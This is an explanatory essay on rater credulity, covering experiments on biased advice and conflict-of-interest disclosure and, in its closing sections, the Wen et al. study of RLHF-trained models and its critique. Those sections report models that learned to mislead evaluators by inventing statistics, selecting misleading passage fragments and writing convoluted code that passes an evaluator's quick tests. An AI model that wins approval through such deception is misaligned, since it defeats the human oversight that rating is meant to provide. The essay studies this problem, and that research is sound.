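Cursed raters trust convincing answers slightly too little, so cursedness can't explain why raters approve too many polished mistakes. But cursed raters are too lenient towards unconvincing answers, and they would be too lenient towards omissions for the same reason. When a seller hides a test score, for example, a cursed buyer's estimate of the product's quality stays too close to the average of all products. Credulity and cursedness therefore lead to opposite errors about a speaker's boasts, but a cursed listener's generous reading of silence can easily be mistaken for credulity.

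Eyster and Rabin report that any χ above 0 and up to 0.6 fits almost all the experiments they analysed better than full rationality does. The exception was voting in three-person juries. In auctions with three bidders, people overbid by more than even full cursedness predicts. Their original model doesn't distinguish between behaviour people see and behaviour they only imagine, although Eyster and Rabin suspected that people reason better about what they have seen. Cohen and Li (2022) build that difference into a model whose players learn from events they observe but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical ones. Raters see the answer on the screen, but the answers that training has made rarer are hypothetical to them.

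### Laboratory tests of biased advice

In the laboratory, experimenters can set the speaker's bias and tell both speaker and listener what it is. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) modelled their experiment, which Crawford describes, on a stock analyst who publicly kept a favourable rating on a company he privately disparaged. A sender saw the true number, from 1 to 5, and sent the receiver a number from the same range. The receiver then chose a number and did best by matching the true one. The sender did best if the receiver's choice was 0, 1 or 2 above the true number, depending on the treatment.

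With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, receivers facing a bias of 1 can learn at most whether the number is a 1 or something higher, and those facing a bias of 2 should ignore the message and choose 3. Contrary to these predictions, senders exaggerated but still sent higher numbers when the true number was higher, and receivers still followed their messages. The link between the true number and the receiver's choice did weaken as the bias grew, as the theory predicts.

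At least some of the receivers' trust was an error, because they chose higher numbers than the best reply to what senders actually did. That best reply is a fairer standard than the theory's prediction. Senders were more honest than the theory predicts, so receivers who believed them more than it predicts weren't necessarily making a mistake. Most of the behaviour resembled one, two or three steps of reasoning that starts from honest senders and believing receivers.

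Cai and Wang (2006) had already named this pattern in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied on the messages more. Both groups' average earnings were still very close to the theoretical prediction, so the extra trust did the average receiver little harm when senders were more honest than predicted. The same trust would do more harm with a dishonest sender. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants who played the five-number game, and behaviour closer to equilibrium in a simplified version with three numbers.

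Listeners make a related error when a speaker stays silent. In an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), which Eyster and Rabin reanalysed, four sellers each had an object worth between 1 and 125 cents to any buyer. Each seller could truthfully reveal the object's value or conceal it, and four bidders then competed for the object. Concealment would have gained sellers nothing if bidders had been fully sceptical, whereas sellers would have concealed every value below 63 cents if bidders had been fully cursed.

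Sellers concealed the values of 85 of 240 objects. These objects were worth 31 cents on average, but the average winning bid was 39 cents. When sellers revealed the value, the winning bid roughly matched it, so bidders could use a value they were told well enough. The 8-cent gap somewhat overstates the typical bidder's error, because the winner of an auction tends to be the most optimistic bidder.

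Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, removed the auction by pairing one sender with one receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too favourably about what was withheld. Their stated beliefs matched their guesses, which suggests that they misjudged the silence and weren't merely careless. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

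Discounting is probably harder for raters than for the participants in these games. The participants knew the speaker's exact incentive and the direction of the bias it created, and the messages they judged could be as simple as a single number. A rater reads several paragraphs from a model whose training may have affected the wording, the choice of facts or the length.

### Investors and analysts' recommendations

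Stock recommendations offer a test of whether listeners discount bias when real money is at stake. Analysts tend to rate shares too favourably, particularly when their employer is affiliated with the bank that underwrote the shares (handled their sale to the public). An investor who allows for this bias should read "buy" as a weak endorsement and "hold" as a suggestion to sell.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives*, used New York Stock Exchange trading records to compare large traders, mostly institutions, with small ones, mostly individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy". In their earlier working paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders did not react unusually to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing unusual after a "hold", much as the words literally advise. Large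 traders also discounted favourable recommendations more when the analyst was affiliated, whereas small traders made no distinction. Small traders' trading pattern led to lower returns than their level of risk would normally earn.

*Analyze this* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2006) describes similar results from more than 50,000 reports that 2,794 analysts issued between 1993 and 1999. People making smaller trades and people making larger ones both reacted to the reports, but those making smaller trades seemed less aware of analysts' conflicts and earned less from following the advice.

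The small traders clearly discounted too little, though the trading records can't show why. Some may never have heard that analysts' ratings run high, and others may have known but not bothered to look up an analyst's affiliation. Both cases count as incentive neglect if the information was within reach, but a warning would help the first group more. Small traders may also have failed to react to "hold" because people can't easily sell shares they don't own. That wouldn't explain why they treated "buy" recommendations from affiliated and independent analysts alike.

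Paid raters probably fall between the two groups. They do the work regularly, as institutional traders do, but few have research departments. Unlike both groups, they lose nothing directly when they misjudge an answer.

### What experience changes

Feedback reduced the error in the concealment experiments. Among bidders who had played more than ten rounds, concealed objects were worth 23 cents and sold for 27. By subtraction, bidders overpaid by about 10 cents in the earlier rounds, so experience cut the overpayment by more than half. Sellers also concealed fewer objects, 32 of 120 in the later rounds compared with 53 of 120 in the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues' finding about excessive trust applies specifically to receivers without repeated feedback.

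Experience helped much less in a game where the lesson was harder to see. Eyster and Rabin describe a test by Ball, Bazerman and Carroll in which people bid for a company without knowing its value, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company was worth one and a half times as much to the bidder as to its owner, who knew the value and sold only if the bid exceeded it. A successful bid of 0.6 buys a company worth on average 0.3 to its owner and 0.45 to the bidder. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Over 20 rounds, with the result announced after each, the average bid fell only from 0.57 to 0.55.

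The difference may lie in how clearly each outcome reveals the mistake. A third of successful bids in the company game make a profit, because the owner sometimes sells a company worth nearly as much as the bid. A bidder who has just made money has little reason to doubt the strategy. Raters could face the same problem even if an employer told them the right answers, since a convincing answer from the model in the worked example is right 56% of the time.

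Most raters don't get even that much feedback, and Eyster and Rabin argue that full cursedness could persist among people who see how others behave but never learn how things turned out.

Senders also change their behavior with experience. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, ran a game in which two senders with private motives advised one receiver. The senders exaggerated more as the game went on, and communication broke down. A discount that a listener learned in the early rounds and kept fixed would have become less adequate in later ones.

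### When training fits the speaker to the listener's mistakes

In all these sender-receiver models, the speaker's interest exists before the conversation. The broker wants savers to expect a higher return, and b measures how much higher. An AI model trained on approval has no such fixed interest, because training moves it towards whatever raters reward. The direction of its bias therefore depends partly on the raters' mistakes. Where raters can recognise a correct answer, training rewards accuracy, and the sender-receiver models would overstate the conflict of interest between speaker and listener.

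Kartik and colleagues' model of a speaker addressing a crowd comes closest to describing RLHF. The speaker knows how credulous people respond and cares only about the average response. A reward model fitted to many raters' choices supplies much the same information. But in RLHF each comparison between two answers counts as one choice, however badly an answer deceives the rater, so a few very credulous raters can't pull the average as far as they do in the theory.

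In another version of their model, Kartik and colleagues give the speaker a penalty for lying equal to k times the square of the lie's size, which keeps the exaggeration below b/k. The penalty that keeps a language model from drifting too far from its original version during training plays a similar role, but it grows with distance from the original model's behavior instead of distance from the truth. It therefore does little to discourage a misleading phrase that the original model already used often.

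The biggest omission in the models is variation in the discount across features of an answer. They usually give each listener a single level of credulity, number of reasoning steps or value of χ, but real raters may be wary of some features and easily impressed by others. Suppose raters remove 90% of the undeserved credit that they would otherwise give for a confident tone, but only 20% of the credit for an elaborate but irrelevant calculation. If the untrained model's answers contain one point of undeserved credit from each, raters remove 1.1 of the 2 points, a discount of 55%. If training then shifts both points to calculations, the same raters remove only 0.4 points, and their overall discount falls to 20% although none of them has become more trusting. An estimate of how much raters discount one version of a model may therefore be too high for the next.

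## Does disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest help the person advised?

In most laboratory games with biased senders, the receivers know the sender's incentive from the start. Savers, patients and raters often don't, and the usual remedy is to disclose it to them. Stock analysts state their conflicts of interest on television, and doctors list their funders when they publish research. Knowing about a conflict should help people judge the advice, but advisers who know their listeners have been warned may change what they say, and the listeners then need to discount the advice more than before.

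### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the method and figures in full. The 147 Carnegie Mellon University students who took part acted as either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator.

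Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of the two groups with conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid, while in the other the estimator learned nothing about the adviser's pay.

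| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

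Conflicted advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators made larger errors after disclosure and earned about a fifth less, while advisers earned more. The difference in errors was statistically significant, but the differences in earnings fell just short of the usual threshold (p = .052 for estimators and p = .07 for advisers).

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators' guesses rose by only $1.33. Estimators therefore removed $2.67 of the added bias, or about two thirds. The warning doesn't account for all of that reduction, because estimators had also seen the jar and never followed suggestions fully. When advisers had an undisclosed conflict, their suggestions were $3.68 higher than those of advisers with no conflict, and estimators' guesses were $2.60 higher, or 71% as much. At that rate, an extra $4.00 in suggestions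 would have raised guesses by about $2.83, so the warning itself seems to have removed about $1.50 of the $4.00. These figures are rough, since neither the rise in guesses nor the increase in discounting was statistically significant.

The estimators who received the disclosure earned the least, even though their average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. Participants in general undervalued the jars, and the advisers' exaggeration happened to cancel that error. But pay depended on the accuracy of each guess, and these estimators' guesses also seemed more scattered. Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what the advisers without a conflict thought it was worth. By that measure, disclosure cut estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, a significant drop. The adjustment is reasonable, but the task isn't a clean test of discounting, because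 the inflated advice was close to the truth by accident.

### House prices

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second test that avoids this problem. According to the fuller account in Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, while their advisers also knew its tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers in the disclosure groups had to write out the disclosure by hand.

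When advisers had no conflict, they suggested about $204,000 on average, with or without disclosure, and estimators discounted that by less than $1,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

This time the warning clearly made estimators more sceptical. Without disclosure, advisers exaggerated by about $31,000 relative to their own private estimates, and estimators took off about $11,000, or 36%. With disclosure, advisers exaggerated by about $52,000, and estimators took off about $26,000, or 50%. The exaggeration left over still grew, from about $20,000 to $26,000. The fall in estimators' earnings from $1.37 to $0.87 per house was statistically significant, but the $8,400 rise in their average guess was not.

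In both experiments, participants learned the true values in the later rounds, but this did not noticeably help the estimators. Cain warns against reading much into that because there were so few rounds, and notes that real house buyers seldom get feedback this good.

### Why a warning doesn't undo the advice

Part of the explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number a person has just considered. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. Their guesses at the true year then leaned towards that number. Anchoring also affects professionals. When Northcraft and Neale changed a property's listing price, estate agents' appraisals moved with it.

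Anchoring doesn't depend on trust, so a warning may not reduce it. Cain and Moore tested this in an unpublished experiment with 112 students, who estimated quantities such as the US population. Before answering, each student considered a figure either 50% above or 50% below the truth. Each then read that the figure was random, that its source might have had some motive, that its source wanted them to answer too high, or that its source wanted them to answer too low. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference, even those that gave the direction of the bias. The students were spread over eight combinations of figure and warning, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

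People may also lack a realistic idea of how advisers behave. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that a listener has to predict how the conflict affects the advice and then how disclosure changes it further. The coin-jar estimators could hardly have known that the conflict shifted the advice by about $3 and disclosure by nearly another $4. People also tend to picture a conflict of interest as a choice between honesty and corruption, but much bias is unconscious. A patient who trusts a doctor's character may therefore see little to correct. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced.

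A disclosure can even raise trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that blog readers could take a short, conspicuous disclosure as a sign that the blogger was an expert. The effect depended on whether readers processed the disclosure automatically or thought about it.

### Why advisers exaggerated more

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers exaggerate because they expect a warned listener to discount their advice. The broker who raises a forecast to offset savers' caution is an example. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead a listener who has had fair warning.

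Follow-up studies in the 2011 article tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less, apparently because they expected listeners to dismiss anything extreme. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that strategic exaggeration makes little sense for a purely selfish adviser, who should have exaggerated as much as possible all along. It makes more sense if the adviser had moral qualms about exaggerating.

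### Following advice that people distrust

A person can rightly discount advice and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired members of the public as advisers and choosers. The chooser could roll one of two dice, each with its own list of six prizes. Die A's prizes were clearly better, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred them. A conflicted adviser got to roll a die only if the chooser picked die B. Choosers saw both prize lists before deciding, and their advisers watched them decide.

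When a conflicted adviser recommended die B, 53% of choosers who didn't know about the conflict took it (Loewenstein and colleagues give 52%), compared with 81% of those whose adviser had disclosed it in writing. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more uncomfortable to refuse.

An adviser who discloses an interest in the chooser's decision has, in effect, asked for a favour. Sah and colleagues call the resulting pressure to comply the panhandler effect. A related pressure is insinuation anxiety, which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain examined mainly in medical scenarios (*Insinuation Anxiety*, 2018). Once a doctor has disclosed a payment, a patient who rejects the doctor's recommendation may seem to be accusing the doctor of corruption.

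Later experiments varied the prizes and the chooser's privacy. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse die after an adviser recommended it.

| Setting | No disclosure | Disclosure by the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Choice in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| Same choosers, after a private chance to reconsider | 28% | 50% |
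| Choice made in private from the start | 15% | 59% |

Privacy helped a good deal, but disclosure still increased compliance when choosers decided alone. In that experiment the adviser could receive a $5 voucher, so choosers knew that someone would lose out if they refused.

The source of the disclosure also mattered. Compliance fell from 84% to 52% when a note from the experimenters replaced the adviser's own statement. In a further experiment, compliance was 92% when advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, 72% when the experimenters disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 47% when the experimenters disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge. The experimenters' notes removed the extra pressure, but it is unclear whether they helped beyond that, since 52% is about what the first experiment found with no disclosure.

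These choosers did not neglect the incentive in their judgement. They rated die A as more attractive and knew the adviser had not put their interests first. The study is about what people do under social pressure after reaching a sound conclusion.

### What carries over to an AI model

The panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety both require an adviser whom the listener could disappoint or offend. A rater marking a model's answer alone at a screen faces neither pressure in a similar form. The warning would also normally come from the employer, making it similar to the third-party disclosures that reduced compliance.

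Moral licensing requires a conscience, and a model trained on ratings doesn't have to overcome guilt before it produces a misleading answer, so warning raters can't relieve it of guilt. The developer's staff, though, could feel licensed to do less about the conflict if they came to think the warning had dealt with it. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) suggest that disclosure may do the most harm when it replaces efforts to reduce conflicts.

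Strategic exaggeration would probably work differently in training. Human advisers exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect. Ordinary training on ratings doesn't anticipate a discount, and a habit spreads less when it earns less credit. If a warning led raters to halve the extra credit they gave the misleading habit in the earlier example, one round of training would take it from 40% of answers to about 46% instead of 52%. But training could then favour other misleading habits that the warning didn't bring to mind. A model that could tell its raters had been warned might also act more like the coin-jar advisers.

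Anchoring and the lack of a realistic picture of the sender both arise in the receiver, so they could affect raters even when the sender is a model. A rater who reads a model's answer before thinking about the question has an anchor. Raters have even less basis than patients for predicting how an incentive changes what the sender says. They might even take a disclosure that a model had learned from many thousands of human judgements as a recommendation, much as readers took bloggers' disclosures as a sign of expertise.

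### Peer reviewers, doctors and jurors

Peer review resembles rating more closely than guessing the value of a jar's contents does, because reviewers read a document, score its quality on a fixed scale and have no personal stake in the answer. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. For almost four years, some reviewers of each manuscript received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements by email and others didn't. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, so fear of offending them can't have played much part.

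The statements made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale of overall desirability, the 888 manuscripts in the main analysis averaged 2.74 from reviewers who received the statements and 2.70 from those who didn't. Among the 319 manuscripts whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the statements and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so if reviewers marked these manuscripts down at all, it was probably by no more than 0.05 points. Editors had earlier said a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper.

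Of the reviewers who received the statements and answered a follow-up survey, 78% said they remembered them. Reviewers considered conflicts important and believed strongly that they could correct for them. But when the survey asked what score they would have given without the statement, or with it, their answers hardly differed from their actual scores.

Some of this may not be neglect. Nobody knows how much lower these papers' scores should have been, and the declared conflicts included government and university grants. Reviewers' agreement that authors who declared conflicts had significant ones averaged only 2.11 out of 5. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts reported commercial funding. For those, the average scores were 2.88 with the disclosure statement and 2.85 without, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.24 to 0.30, so reviewers may have applied a modest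 discount. Perhaps the most useful finding for rating work is that reviewers were confident they could correct for conflicts but showed no visible correction. John and colleagues observe that no one tells reviewers how a conflict should change a score. A rater who learned only that a model was trained on approval would also lack that guidance.

Doctors have discounted evidence more when the incentive behind it was hard to miss. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the medical journal NEJM's blog, describes a study in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists to assess summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in scientific rigour and disclosed funding. The doctors were less willing to believe and act on trials with industry funding. They also distinguished well between strong and weak designs, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

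Kesselheim's team worried that the doctors had discounted trials too heavily based on who funded them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a Harvard centre for health law, reports that the doctors applied the discount regardless of a trial's quality, whereas the researchers thought rigour should matter most. The worry has some merit, because a funder has less opportunity to bias the result of a large, randomised, blinded trial. Some discount may still be right, since a funder can also influence which trials take place and which results are published.

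The internists knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, which probably made them more sceptical than usual. In Lacasse and Leo's *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (2011), clinicians gave an invented antidepressant study credibility scores about 31% lower when it disclosed several conflicts. But in another randomised study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists did not judge a trial less credible when they learned of its industry funding, despite their critical attitudes towards drug companies. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also randomised, found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. John and colleagues suspect that experiments showing doctors several abstracts with different funders draw attention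 to the funding in a way that ordinary reading doesn't. If so, raters might respond well to a disclosure in a short test but much less over weeks of work.

Jurors give verdicts instead of scores, so their task is closer to marking an answer correct or incorrect. Neuschatz and colleagues gave mock jurors a trial transcript. For some, it included testimony from a jailhouse informant or an accomplice that the defendant had confessed. Half the transcripts disclosed that the witness stood to gain leniency or a reward. This information did not change verdicts in either of two experiments, according to The Jury Expert. In the second, jurors attributed the witness's decision to testify almost entirely to personal factors, much as readers attribute an assigned essay to the writer's own views.

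Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because 25 of 28 people in an additional check remembered the incentive. But the experiments were too small to rule out a weak effect. The first had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and the second had about a 21% chance. Jurors may also discount testimony without changing their verdict, for example if their confidence in guilt falls from 95% to 85%. In the follow-up experiments in *Secondary confessions, expert testimony, and unreliable testimony*, some jurors learned that the informant had testified in 5 or 20 earlier cases, and others heard an expert explain why such witnesses are unreliable. The share of guilty verdicts didn't change with the informant's history, the expert testimony or the incentive.

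### How far the findings hold up

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 research and records it as successful. Sunita Sah, a co-author of the die-roll experiments, published it in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 2019. In Sah's version of the house-price study, conflicted advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but there was little or no sign that the people they advised guessed higher, made larger errors or discounted the advice more. A financial loss to those people from disclosure appeared only when Sah combined the results with those of the original study.

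How advisers respond to disclosure is therefore better established than how estimators do. This limits what the research can predict about raters, because the advisers' response is also the part of the finding least likely to carry over to a model. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reached a milder conclusion from their experiment, that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurts nor helps.

Whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more seems to depend on the setting. Sah (*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Cain and Banker object that in some of these experiments the medical advisers knew for certain which option was better, while the financial advisers didn't. The difference might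 then come from how easily an adviser could claim to have made an honest mistake.

They make the same objection to two other favourable studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback over many rounds and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it reduced bias when listeners could penalise advisers. In both studies, the advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's study, bad advice was also certain to be penalised if the listener chose to impose the penalty. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but Church and Kuang acknowledge the limitation. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary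 where advisers compete for clients.

Raters are in a weak position on both counts. A low rating penalises a model, but only for faults the rater notices, which is the weakness Cain and Banker identify in real advice. Feedback would be easier to supply, because an employer could mix in questions with known answers and show raters which convincing answers were wrong. Such questions may differ, though, from the ones raters find hardest to check. It may also help to show raters unconflicted advice for comparison. Loewenstein and colleagues, citing work by Christopher Robertson in support, report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they saw the two together, but only under nearly perfect conditions.

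Disclosure can also work by changing the adviser's conduct, even if the people advised make poor use of it. Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed earlier research on health and safety warnings and note that the benefits came more often from how the organisations that had to disclose responded than from how readers did. Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to prescribers, and led to higher payments to fewer doctors. With AI models, the developer is the party that could respond in this way, since it decides how much of the training depends on approval.

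## Do raters approve more wrong answers after a model is trained on approval?

Research on disclosure concerns human advisers, but Wen and colleagues studied AI models trained on approval. Paid evaluators accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more of the models' wrong answers after the training than before it. Critics have since found faults in how the team trained its question-answering models. The design also can't show whether evaluators neglected the incentive or just failed to find the mistakes.

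### The experiment

The first task was reading comprehension. A model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), along with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

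Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write the programs. They first taught each model to imitate existing solutions, which produced the "before" version. They then used reinforcement learning to raise each model's score on a stand-in for human approval.

The team tried two stand-ins for human verdicts on the questions. One was a task-specific reward model, fitted to verdicts from an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments for competing answers. The other was a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple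 tests. The rule matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers, and ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. After a practice round, the team had dropped people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on the verdict and their stated confidence.

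| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The comparison is slightly unfair to the evaluators, because the team counted "not sure" as a rejection.

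If the models' accuracy stayed exactly level, we can work out the source of the extra mistakes from the changes in approval and error rate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made about 16 more errors per hundred verdicts. About 11 of these came from accepting wrong answers and 5 from rejecting right ones, so evaluators had become both more accepting and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the general reward and with programs, nearly all the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers.

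Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with programs. The last figure comes from only ten people, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = .049).

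As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing because this training did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This supports the view that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

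### How the wrong answers got through

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. At first this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but evaluators found it more convincing after training. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics on economic returns, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its mistake easy to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their errors about cause and effect were subtler.

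Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first. One evaluator accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs used fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to test the code rather than read it. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

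### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage when scoring answers, so the scores could only reward arguments that sounded good, whether or not the answer was correct. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, less than a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left out information needed to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases, so the model could do little except guess and make the guess sound plausible.

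Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, but training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy. The shortened passages therefore explain much of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

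According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design because it is also part of realistic human evaluation. This reply is partly convincing, since most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and a reward model trained on three-minute verdicts would also reward many plausible errors. But people in a hurry still catch some mistakes, and developers would normally let the model read the text it is asked about.

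The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, and a well-run training process would probably have a smaller effect. It does less to weaken the findings about people. The evaluators could read the passage and still accepted more of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound plausible. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The criticism has also done less so far to weaken the programming result. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics did not retrain the programming model.

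### Missing an error and neglecting an incentive

Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators which version of the model had written an output. This made the comparison fair, but it also kept evaluators from adjusting specifically for the trained version. At most, they could have been more skeptical of every output because they suspected that some came from a model trained to win approval.

Even if evaluators had known which answers came from the trained version, their approvals would not have shown whether they neglected the incentive. In the worked example, a rater who fully accounts for the training still gives a convincing answer a 0.56 chance of being correct, and so approves it, as would a rater who ignored the training.

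Evaluators' stated confidence could reveal the difference, but the pay for judging programs discouraged them from expressing doubt. An evaluator who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could expect to earn $5.80 by declaring full confidence, $3.20 by declaring 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Declaring full confidence also paid best for someone who thought the program was 80% likely to be correct, so an evaluator whose belief fell from 80% to 60% had no financial reason to change the answer. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

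To isolate neglect, researchers would need to have raters judge the same answers from the trained and untrained versions, with a random half told how developers had trained the model behind each answer. Raters would estimate the probability that each answer was correct and earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. If the informed raters gave the trained model's convincing answers the same probability as the uninformed raters did, they would be neglecting the incentive. If they gave a lower probability, closer to the true share of correct answers, they would be allowing for the incentive, even if they found no more errors. Researchers could use the ratings of the untrained model's answers to check whether the information had simply made raters harsher about everything.

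Another group could receive the same answers with the relevant evidence marked. If this group approved fewer wrong answers, the difference would show how many mistakes raters accept because they can't find the error in the time available.

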